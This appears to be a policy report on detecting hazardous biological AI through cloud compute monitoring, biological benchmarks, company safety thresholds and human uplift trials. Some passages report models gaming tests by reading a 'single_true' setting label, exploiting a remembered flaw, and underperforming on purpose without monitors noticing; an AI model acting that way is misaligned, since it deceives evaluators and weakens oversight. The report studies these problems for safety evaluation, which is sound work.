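| Threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 69 million | About 8 years |
| Largest Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 million | About 2 months |
| Former US threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 69,000 | About 3 days |
| Original Evo | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9,000 | 9 hours |
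| A small run | 10^20 | 69 | 4 minutes |

The assumed speed is fairly optimistic. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. Their estimate implies roughly half the assumed speed, which would nearly double every figure in the chip-hours column. The chip-hours differ so much between rows that this would hardly affect which runs a provider would notice.

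### Which runs would stand out

A run of 10^26 operations ties up tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, so no provider could overlook it. A run the size of Evo 2's would probably also put its developer among a provider's larger customers. Whether a run of 10^23 operations stands out depends on the customer. It would take a hundred chips about a month, which is routine for an AI company but unusual for a university virology group.

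A run of 10^20 operations would not stand out. It requires 69 chip-hours, so a single machine with eight chips could finish it overnight. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used about 117 chip-hours on the experiments for one workshop paper. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a university cluster with 448 graphics chips, which could supply 69 chip-hours in under ten minutes, although its chips were older and slower than those assumed here.

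Fine-tuning often falls in this range. Adjusting all 7 billion parameters of a model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations by the formula for training compute, or about 29 chip-hours. A provider that keeps a running total can therefore detect the training of a large new biological model, but will miss most work that adapts an existing one.

These schemes were designed for much bigger projects. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if its internal network was fast enough. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes.

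### Recognising AI training

Chip-hours measure how much work a customer did but not what kind. To find out the kind, researchers use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Training a very large model should leave a distinctive pattern in a provider's readings, because thousands of chips stay busy at a steady rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways, and send little to the outside internet.

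Heim and colleagues cite 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, the university cluster mentioned above. Ansari presents the same figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment did not test that, because every job in the dataset trained a neural network. Tang and colleagues had built the dataset by running 3,430 jobs and labelling them by hand. The networks belonged to ten families, designed for images, text or graphs (data about things and the links between them), which the team divided into 26 finer classes.

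In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to identify which neural network a chip was running from seven readings, including its temperature, power draw and memory use. They cut each recording into equal windows and gave the classifiers the average or the spread of the readings in each window. The best classifiers were right at least 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the best method that used only one stretch of each recording.

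The 95% figure therefore measures only how well a classifier can tell one kind of AI training from another. The labelled data contained no jobs such as weather simulations, so the figure doesn't show how well a classifier could tell those from AI training. The figure may also be somewhat too high. Many jobs ran on several chips, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have assigned each chip's recording separately to training or testing when they divided their 19,481 recordings. If so, the classifier could have been trained on one chip's recording of a job and tested on another chip's recording of the same job.

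Later experiments tested whether AI training looks different from other computing. Rahman and Tajdari took nine standard readings every second from nine models of Nvidia chip while the chips trained AI models, ran finished ones, or did other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In baseline tests, a classifier using these readings was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a job was AI training, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not. It was less reliable on types of chip it had not learned from.

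In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier used these to distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were new to it. This makes it more likely that the difference between these workloads is physical and not a quirk of one dataset. But a cloud provider's normal records are much less detailed than these recordings, and a data centre has thousands of chips working together.

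Real customers' jobs are also more varied than those in an experiment. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a provider reports its findings to a regulator. At Rahman and Tajdari's lower rate, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs with no AI training would wrongly flag about 300. Even a correct flag shows only that a customer is training AI, which is legal and common.

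### Recognising biology

No published study seems to have tested whether usage data can separate biological AI work from other AI work. The closest is *Minos* (2026), which profiled OpenFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, alongside language models, image recognition and physics simulations. It grouped these programs by how they used power and the chip's resources. The groups do not correspond to scientific fields, because programs from different fields can look alike on those measures.

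A classifier might well learn to recognise one popular biological program, as Weiss and colleagues recognised particular networks. Recognising biological work in general looks much harder, because chip readings reflect a model's size and design, and developers use similar designs for protein sequences and text. Two otherwise identical runs, one on plant proteins and one on viral proteins, would probably differ very little in power draw or memory use.

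Compute providers can't rely on program names to identify a customer's work either. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) covers publicly funded American supercomputers from 2011 to 2017. Their operators could name the program behind only about 39% of the computing, mostly because many machines did not yet record it. If a job ran in Python, a programming language that AI researchers use heavily, the record showed "python" rather than the name of the scientist's program.

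Heim and colleagues see more promise in confidential computing. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can confirm a fact about a job without revealing anything else. A customer might use it to prove that a training run did or did not include a particular dataset. Developers had not fully validated the technique when Heim and colleagues wrote, and they list detecting biological sequence data among the problems that need more research. Someone would also have to decide which datasets matter, as Bloomfield and colleagues try to do with their Biosecurity Data Levels.

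### Running a finished model

Running a trained model also requires computation, about a third as many operations per token as training. Passing a billion nucleotides through the largest Evo 2 would therefore require about 8 × 10^19 operations, or 56 chip-hours at the speed assumed above. A real job might take several times longer, because chips tend to work less efficiently when a model produces its output one token at a time, but it would still be a small order for a cloud provider.

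The computing used to run a trained model has become more important because many models do better when they use more of it on each question. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider whether a cloud provider could watch for unusual surges in this use. They say this could work in principle for tasks that attract misuse and benefit from running a model very heavily, such as searching software for security flaws. But they are unsure whether the amount of computing is unusual enough for a provider to notice, or will remain so.

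One of their own examples supports this doubt. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. A customer's use of a model can easily change that much from one week to the next for ordinary business reasons. The argument is about AI in general, but it probably applies even more strongly to specialised biological models because they are smaller and cheaper to run.

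Goemans and colleagues think a surge would be more useful alongside other evidence. If an automated filter had also flagged dangerous content, the two together might justify examining specific logs, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's known work. A company that hosts the model for its customers may have the access to content that this requires, but a company that only rents out chips generally does not.

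### Objections and replies

Any requirement that providers monitor customers for a government raises privacy questions. Goemans and colleagues cite the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, for the view that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that regulators need only limited information about a small number of customers. Under their proposal, providers would examine only customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and might report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

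That reply works well at 10^26 operations, but a threshold meant to catch hazardous biological models would have to be much lower. A scheme that covered every customer who used 69 chip-hours would include students, small companies and many ordinary laboratories. It would lose the main protection that Heim and colleagues offer, and the provider would still not know which customers were doing biology.

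Usage records can also reveal trade secrets, such as when a drug company begins a large computing project. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed chip readings might expose something about a customer's data. They recommend that providers set strict internal rules on who may see the readings and pass on only the result of a check. When the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, both gain from rapid progress and may be tempted to report falsely, so Heim and colleagues want outside scrutiny in those cases.

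The burden on a provider depends on what it has to do. Chips already provide the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, and taking them does not measurably slow the chip down. An earlier monitoring method needed much more detailed measurements, which made jobs take at least 13 times as long. Following up a warning takes more work than taking a reading, since staff have to question customers and judge their answers. Providers could also lose business if customers moved to countries with lighter rules. Critics raised this objection to the American identity rule, and Heim and colleagues accept that the risk is real. They propose international coordination, which would take substantial diplomacy.

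Much computing also takes place outside commercial clouds. Ansari points out that a provider's records don't cover machines that customers own, or show how much computing one customer uses across several providers. Heim and colleagues would treat a company with its own large data centres as a provider, and they suggest a registry of advanced chips to help check what such companies declare. These measures suit the few organisations with enormous data centres, but they would reveal little about a university department or biotechnology company that owns a few machines, which may be all it needs to fine-tune a biological model.

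Electricity use can reveal a large site even when its owner reports nothing. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. If each chip draws a kilowatt, including cooling, a run of 69 chip-hours would use 69 kilowatt-hours in total, about 2% of BLOOM's daily use. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling or molecular dynamics, the simulation of how molecules move. Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often detection from power use alone raises a false alarm. Outsiders may not be able to take any power readings from state-owned machines.

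## What do biological tests of general-purpose models measure?

Compute records can show that someone trained a large AI model, but hardly anything about the biology it learned. Developers of general-purpose models find that out by testing them, usually before release, and some invite outside specialists to test them too. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method. Some benchmarks test what a model knows, and others test whether it can work out why an experiment failed. The newest ones test whether it can complete a computational biology task by itself.

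### Recalling hazardous knowledge

The simplest test is a multiple-choice exam. WMDP-Bio, the biological part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 questions with four answer choices each. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but exclude the most sensitive material. Researchers usually compare a model's score with the 25% expected from guessing, not with the scores of human experts.

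Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) reports that the benchmark is "now largely saturated", meaning that leading models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer reflect further improvement. A near-perfect score shows that a model has learned a lot of published biology, which is now true of all the leading models.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has written a harder exam called World Class Bio. Its 96 questions cover topics that only a handful of specialists know well. The model answers in its own words, and graders check each answer against a list of points that it must or must not contain. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored 68%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. No human expert had done as well, but SecureBio often gives each expert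 only some of the questions. When SecureBio tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, the only person who beat it on this exam had answered two questions.

### Troubleshooting laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in 2025, covers practical knowledge that someone who knows the theory may still lack, such as why an experiment went wrong. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Virologists wrote the questions and checked one another's work. They chose methods with dual-use potential and excluded overtly hazardous material.

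This scoring rule makes the percentages look low. Someone who guessed true or false for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. Even knowledgeable people lose many points. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, then for a question with six statements:

chance of full credit = q^6

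A person who judges 78% of the statements correctly would score about 22%, and one who judges 90% correctly would score 53%. A large gap in test scores can therefore come from a smaller gap in knowledge.

The 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, which they could use the internet to answer. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an early summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat all the experts, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%. The highest score SecureBio has seen is 57.8%, by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

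OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, combines the virology test with three others that focus on practical laboratory knowledge. For most of these tests, OpenAI set a threshold at roughly the 80th percentile of the experts who took them. The last column counts Astra's refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
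|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322; choose all the true statements | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108; short answers about published laboratory procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60; multiple choice, never published | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
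| TroubleshootingBench | 156; short answers about unpublished procedures | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra fell short of the experts on published procedures but beat them on unpublished ones, although one might expect a model that learns from text to do better on published ones. This may be partly because the errors in the published procedures are egregious, so the scientists found many of them and set a high threshold, while the errors in the unpublished procedures are subtler. The groups were also small. Among 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one participant could change the threshold noticeably.

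### Tasks for agents

Agent benchmarks test whether a model can complete a long piece of work, which an exam can't show. They give the model software tools and an assignment, then score the result. One such suite for biosecurity, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), has tasks that involve planning how to assemble a DNA sequence, testing the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders, and programming a laboratory robot. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the human comparison group consisted of biologists with PhDs, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding. Leading models consistently matched or beat them on tasks built around well-documented procedures.

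GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert on these tasks but did not set a record on any. Its biological reasoning was strong, though it sometimes lost points through simple programming mistakes, such as wrongly indented code. Ben Mueller and Seth Donoughe, who lead SecureBio's AI work, report similarly uneven results on ABLE, a benchmark of nine tasks. Agents could use protein-design software effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a project with many steps (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*).

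Another SecureBio benchmark, ReproBAIT, gives an agent a scientific paper about a biological AI model and has it rebuild the model. A version of Astra without trained refusals recovered 83% of the published performance on six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 82% in an earlier SecureBio report. The two reports probably used different tasks or settings, so Astra's score is comparable only with Sol's 69%. Partly to avoid such discrepancies, SecureBio runs every model under identical configurations for its public dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than three years.

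These results cover only the computational part of biology. The robot task, for instance, tests whether a model can write a program for the robot, not whether the resulting experiment works.

### From a score to a classification

Companies use these scores to decide how strictly to protect a model. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI calls its two biological and chemical levels High and Critical. Anthropic also has two, CB-1 for non-novel chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares the companies' wording.

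| Level | Who would receive help | What they could make | Latest classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices | Known biological or chemical threats | GPT-6 Astra treated as High (September 2026) |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts; or nobody, if the model does all the work | A highly dangerous new kind of threat, in the expert case | Astra below it |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Provisionally crossed since Claude Opus 4 (May 2025); still so for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
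| Anthropic CB-2 | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview below it |

High and CB-1 describe much the same thing, meaningful help for people with little training who want to make a known weapon. OpenAI compares that help with what the tools available in 2021 could give, so a new model can count as High without being any better than models already on sale.

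OpenAI classified Astra as High because the model exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests in the first table. It did so on one of them, the 60-question test, only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI calls the classification precautionary and says further laboratory studies with people might change it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* gives the revised GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Luna the same classification.

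Precaution matters because these tests are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A model that gets basic questions wrong probably can't guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. Correct answers don't show that it can, but they remove the company's reason for confidence that it can't. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used similar reasoning. After testing 18 models, it could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow" warning zone for biological and chemical risk, but said that a firmer claim would need a more detailed study of the threat.

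For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts unpublished laboratory results. Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four. In one, it predicted how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function. It scored 0.40, where the threshold is 0.60 and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting them was difficult. The test subjects, which include this protein and a virus that infects only bacteria, are also not closely related to any weapon. Astra's results are fair evidence that it lacks some abilities an expert designer would want, but it is hard to say how much more capable a model would have to be before it became dangerous.

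Anthropic instead argues in each new model's system card whether the model has crossed a capability level. The April 2026 version of its policy names no tests whose results would settle the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not yet able to help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. It also rated the overall risk from non-novel weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The risk rating was therefore lower for non-novel weapons, the level Anthropic's models had provisionally crossed, partly because the ratings take account of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, as well as what the model can do.

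### Why the thresholds are hard to apply

Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic, in its system card for Opus 4.7, called the CB-1 threshold too loosely specified for anyone to be confident whether a model crosses it. Anthropic also said that, if the wording of CB-2 was taken literally, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 was below CB-2, because a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic treats its own threshold as a poor proxy for the risk behind it.

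Anthropic's reading may well be sensible, since "significant help" could cover a good literature search, and hardly anyone would want to restrict a model for that. But a threshold does little to constrain a company that reinterprets it when a model reaches it, and outsiders can't check the result against the published text. Thresholds this open to interpretation are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them.

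Part of the difficulty is that biological harm requires physical work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts this with cybersecurity, where a model can find a weakness and exploit it directly in software. SecureBio therefore expects biological danger to increase along a spectrum rather than at one clear line.

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' wording with a number. They divide an attack into stages, from planning to release, and multiply the chances of completing each one:

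chance of success = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Each p is the chance of completing a stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. If someone has a 50% chance of completing the planning stage without AI, a perfect planning assistant can at most double the overall chance. If a later physical stage succeeds only 1% of the time, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, however good the planning is. Most existing tests measure the stages where information is the obstacle. This is only partly reassuring, because some physical stages can be completed in more than one way, and laboratory automation may make others easier.

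They could not fill in the formula because there have been too few sophisticated biological attacks to learn from. They also found no biological test that still distinguishes between the best models, has been checked by independent groups and covers every stage. Anthropic ran the trials that come closest to covering every stage, in which people do a task with and without AI, but outsiders could not repeat them. Mueller and Donoughe also call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

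### How scores come out too high

Leaked answers are the most familiar problem. A model may answer a test question correctly from memory because it saw the question during training. OpenAI's clearest example comes from its cybersecurity tests, where Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, then exploited a different, publicly documented one from memory. To reduce the problem in biology, OpenAI increasingly uses unpublished data. In the human protein test, it also excluded the best-studied variants from the set Astra had to predict, since the scientific literature might already contain the answers.

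A test can also accidentally reveal information about its answers. In one of OpenAI's protein-binding tests, exactly one of five candidates was correct, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many to look for. Some intermediate versions of its models inferred this from the label of a setting in the test's software, which contained "single_true". The problem could not be detected from the scores alone. OpenAI found it by reading records of the models' work and has retired the test.

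### How scores come out too low

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many questions in these tests resemble such requests. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses many questions scores low even if it could answer them. SecureBio combines several benchmarks into a single Bio Capabilities Index, on which some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's human pathogen test, yet scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

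There is no neutral way to count refusals. OpenAI's 60-question test shows how much the choice matters. The gap between Astra's two scores corresponds to 16 refused or incomplete answers:

| Treatment of the 16 questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 ÷ 60 | 63.3% |
| Leave them out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86.4% |
| Count them as correct | 54 ÷ 60 | 90.0% |

The threshold is 80%, so Astra fails under the first scoring method and passes under the other two. OpenAI uses the third method as a deliberately high estimate. OpenAI attributes most of the jump in some of Astra's scores to safety training rather than better biology. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which is reasonable when there are few of them. But the score becomes unreliable when a model answers only a small part of a test, because the questions it answers may be unusually easy.

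A better solution is to test a version of the model that its developer has not trained to refuse. On one DNA-screening task, such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a record, while the version intended for release refused outright because its safeguards hid the ability without removing it. A refusal can also contain part of an answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help, then described a safer alternative in a way that supplied much of what the original task required.

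Weak prompting or poor tools can also hide an ability. GPT-5.5 lost points to coding mistakes on tasks whose biology it understood, and better software around the model might have caught them. Results also depend on how much computing the model can use. Anterola and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test in which giving models ten times as many tokens improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI accordingly describes its own results as a lower bound on what Astra could do. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5, whereas a determined user may have months to find a better method.

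The last source of error, which is harder to measure, is that some models recognise when they are being tested and might then perform worse than they could. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, which seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in a trial with human participants, though the trial was so small that chance could explain the difference. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. The experiments don't show whether it tends to do so without that push. Nobody has shown that Astra held back on its biology tests, but the usual check, reading the model's written reasoning, has become less reliable for this model.

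### When a test stops distinguishing models

Neither a high nor a low score is informative once a test is saturated. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level because they may be saturated, although Astra got only 48% on one of them before any adjustment for refusals. OpenAI doesn't explain how a test could be saturated at that score. One possibility is that some of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers, so even a much better model would score only slightly higher.

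Comparisons with people stop measuring progress once a model outscores everyone tested, even if its score can still rise. A model that beats all 36 virologists is at the 100th percentile, and so is every better model. SecureBio has written a second version of the virology test, on which Astra scored 57.7%, almost the same as on the first. New questions can reveal further progress, but a regulator can't learn from them how far beyond the experts a model has to be before it is dangerous.

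### What a high score justifies

A high score is a good reason to look more closely at the model. The developer can test a version without refusals, check whether the model's safeguards hold, and restrict the most sensitive uses until it knows more. Anthropic's stricter protections include filters that check requests as they arrive and manual vetting of customers who want an exemption. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys. Developers still decide how much access outside testers get.

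A high score justifies no conclusion about the conduct of the model's users or its developer, because the tests examine only the model.

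## Do high test scores mean that people get real help?

A model can outscore virologists on an exam and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to test people as well as models, in experiments called human uplift studies.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble those they are worried about, often novices, and randomly assign them to groups. Random assignment tends to even out differences between the groups, such as how motivated their members are. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether a good result came from the tool or from its users.

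In these trials, one group gets AI models and the internet, and the comparison group gets only the internet, because so much biology is already online that someone who succeeds with a chatbot might have succeeded with a search engine. Keeping the two groups separate is getting harder. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of these studies. One pointed out that patients who don't get the drug in a clinical trial probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas people in an internet-only group can easily open a chatbot. Developers may also change a model partway through a study without telling the researchers.

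Before they see any results, the researchers choose a primary outcome, the one measure by which they will judge the study. Otherwise, they could compare the groups in twenty ways and report whichever comparison made the AI look most impressive. Even if the AI made no difference, about one of those twenty comparisons would show an effect by chance, because the usual standard accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each.

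A study also needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 40% to 80%. Two groups of 75 would then have about 30 and 60 successes, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If AI instead doubles the rate from 5% to 10%, the same groups would have about four successes and seven or eight, and chance alone often produces a difference that small.

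### From written plans to laboratory work

Participants in the first studies only wrote plans. In a 2024 RAND exercise, people playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Chan and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, meaning chance could easily explain the gap. The models sometimes refused to help and are long out of date, so the exercise is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's study that year tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild improvement, which was also not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students.

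Later planning trials showed larger gains. A table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists two laboratory pilots from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. The other's results somewhat favoured AI, but with five people in each group, it was too small to support a firm conclusion.

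### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

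The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet-only group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks:

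| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

One more success in the AI group would have made the two overall rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

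The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The trial provided strong evidence against a very large effect. If 40.4% of the AI group had succeeded, about 31 people would have finished the core tasks, but only four did. The models of mid-2025 did not make this work easy for novices in eight weeks. It is still uncertain whether they somewhat increased a small chance of success.

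Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each possible size of effect is. It pooled all five tasks, including the easier ones where more people succeeded. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (This interval has the same upper end as the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. However, they did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had fixed in advance.

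Partial progress also suggested that AI helped modestly, although a person who gets further and still fails has not made a virus. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

One of the models in the trial was o3, which had outscored nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Despite that score, nearly all the novices in the trial were unable to do the laboratory work. However, the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from the models, so it does not show that the score was a false alarm.

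### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much clearer evidence that AI helps novices with work done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, including several that developers use to evaluate models. Some participants could use several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

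| Test | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A DNA design task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The AI group did better on the first seven tests but not on the last. For that test, Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, so participants no longer needed help finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

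Zhang and colleagues summarise their overall result by saying that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Their adjusted figures show accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly a three-and-a-half-fold improvement. That is still a large effect, and even the low end of the interval would be substantial.

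On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. They scored more than five points higher on the virology test. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may explain some of the gap.

The design was weaker than Hong and colleagues' in some respects. The 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds, who did the long coding tasks, were randomly assigned to groups. But the exam questions were all answered by ten people without such backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than most novices at getting useful answers.

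Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the virology test, o3 alone scored 16 points higher than novices who could use o3 and other models. A model's score can therefore overstate how much it helps users, even when they are taking the same test. But users can also outscore the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, although a few participants had found some of the questions online.

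A high score is therefore worth taking seriously as a warning about digital help. The models' safeguards did little to weaken that warning, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Some of these participants may not have tried to get past the safeguards, or may have been refused and not mentioned it.

### Why results on a computer and at the bench can differ

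Benchmark questions are well posed and usually written by experts in technical language. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong, then work out which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a manual task conveys more than reading about it.

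The tests also leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan work with DNA, the model responds only once, while a scientist would go back and forth with it as results came in. The test's creators caution that it doesn't show whether a model improves real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that tests built on the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI has begun to test how models handle these problems.

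A wrong answer on an exam affects only one question, but wrong advice early in a lab project can waste all the work that follows, and a novice may not recognise the error. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but deferring is a good policy only when the model is usually right.

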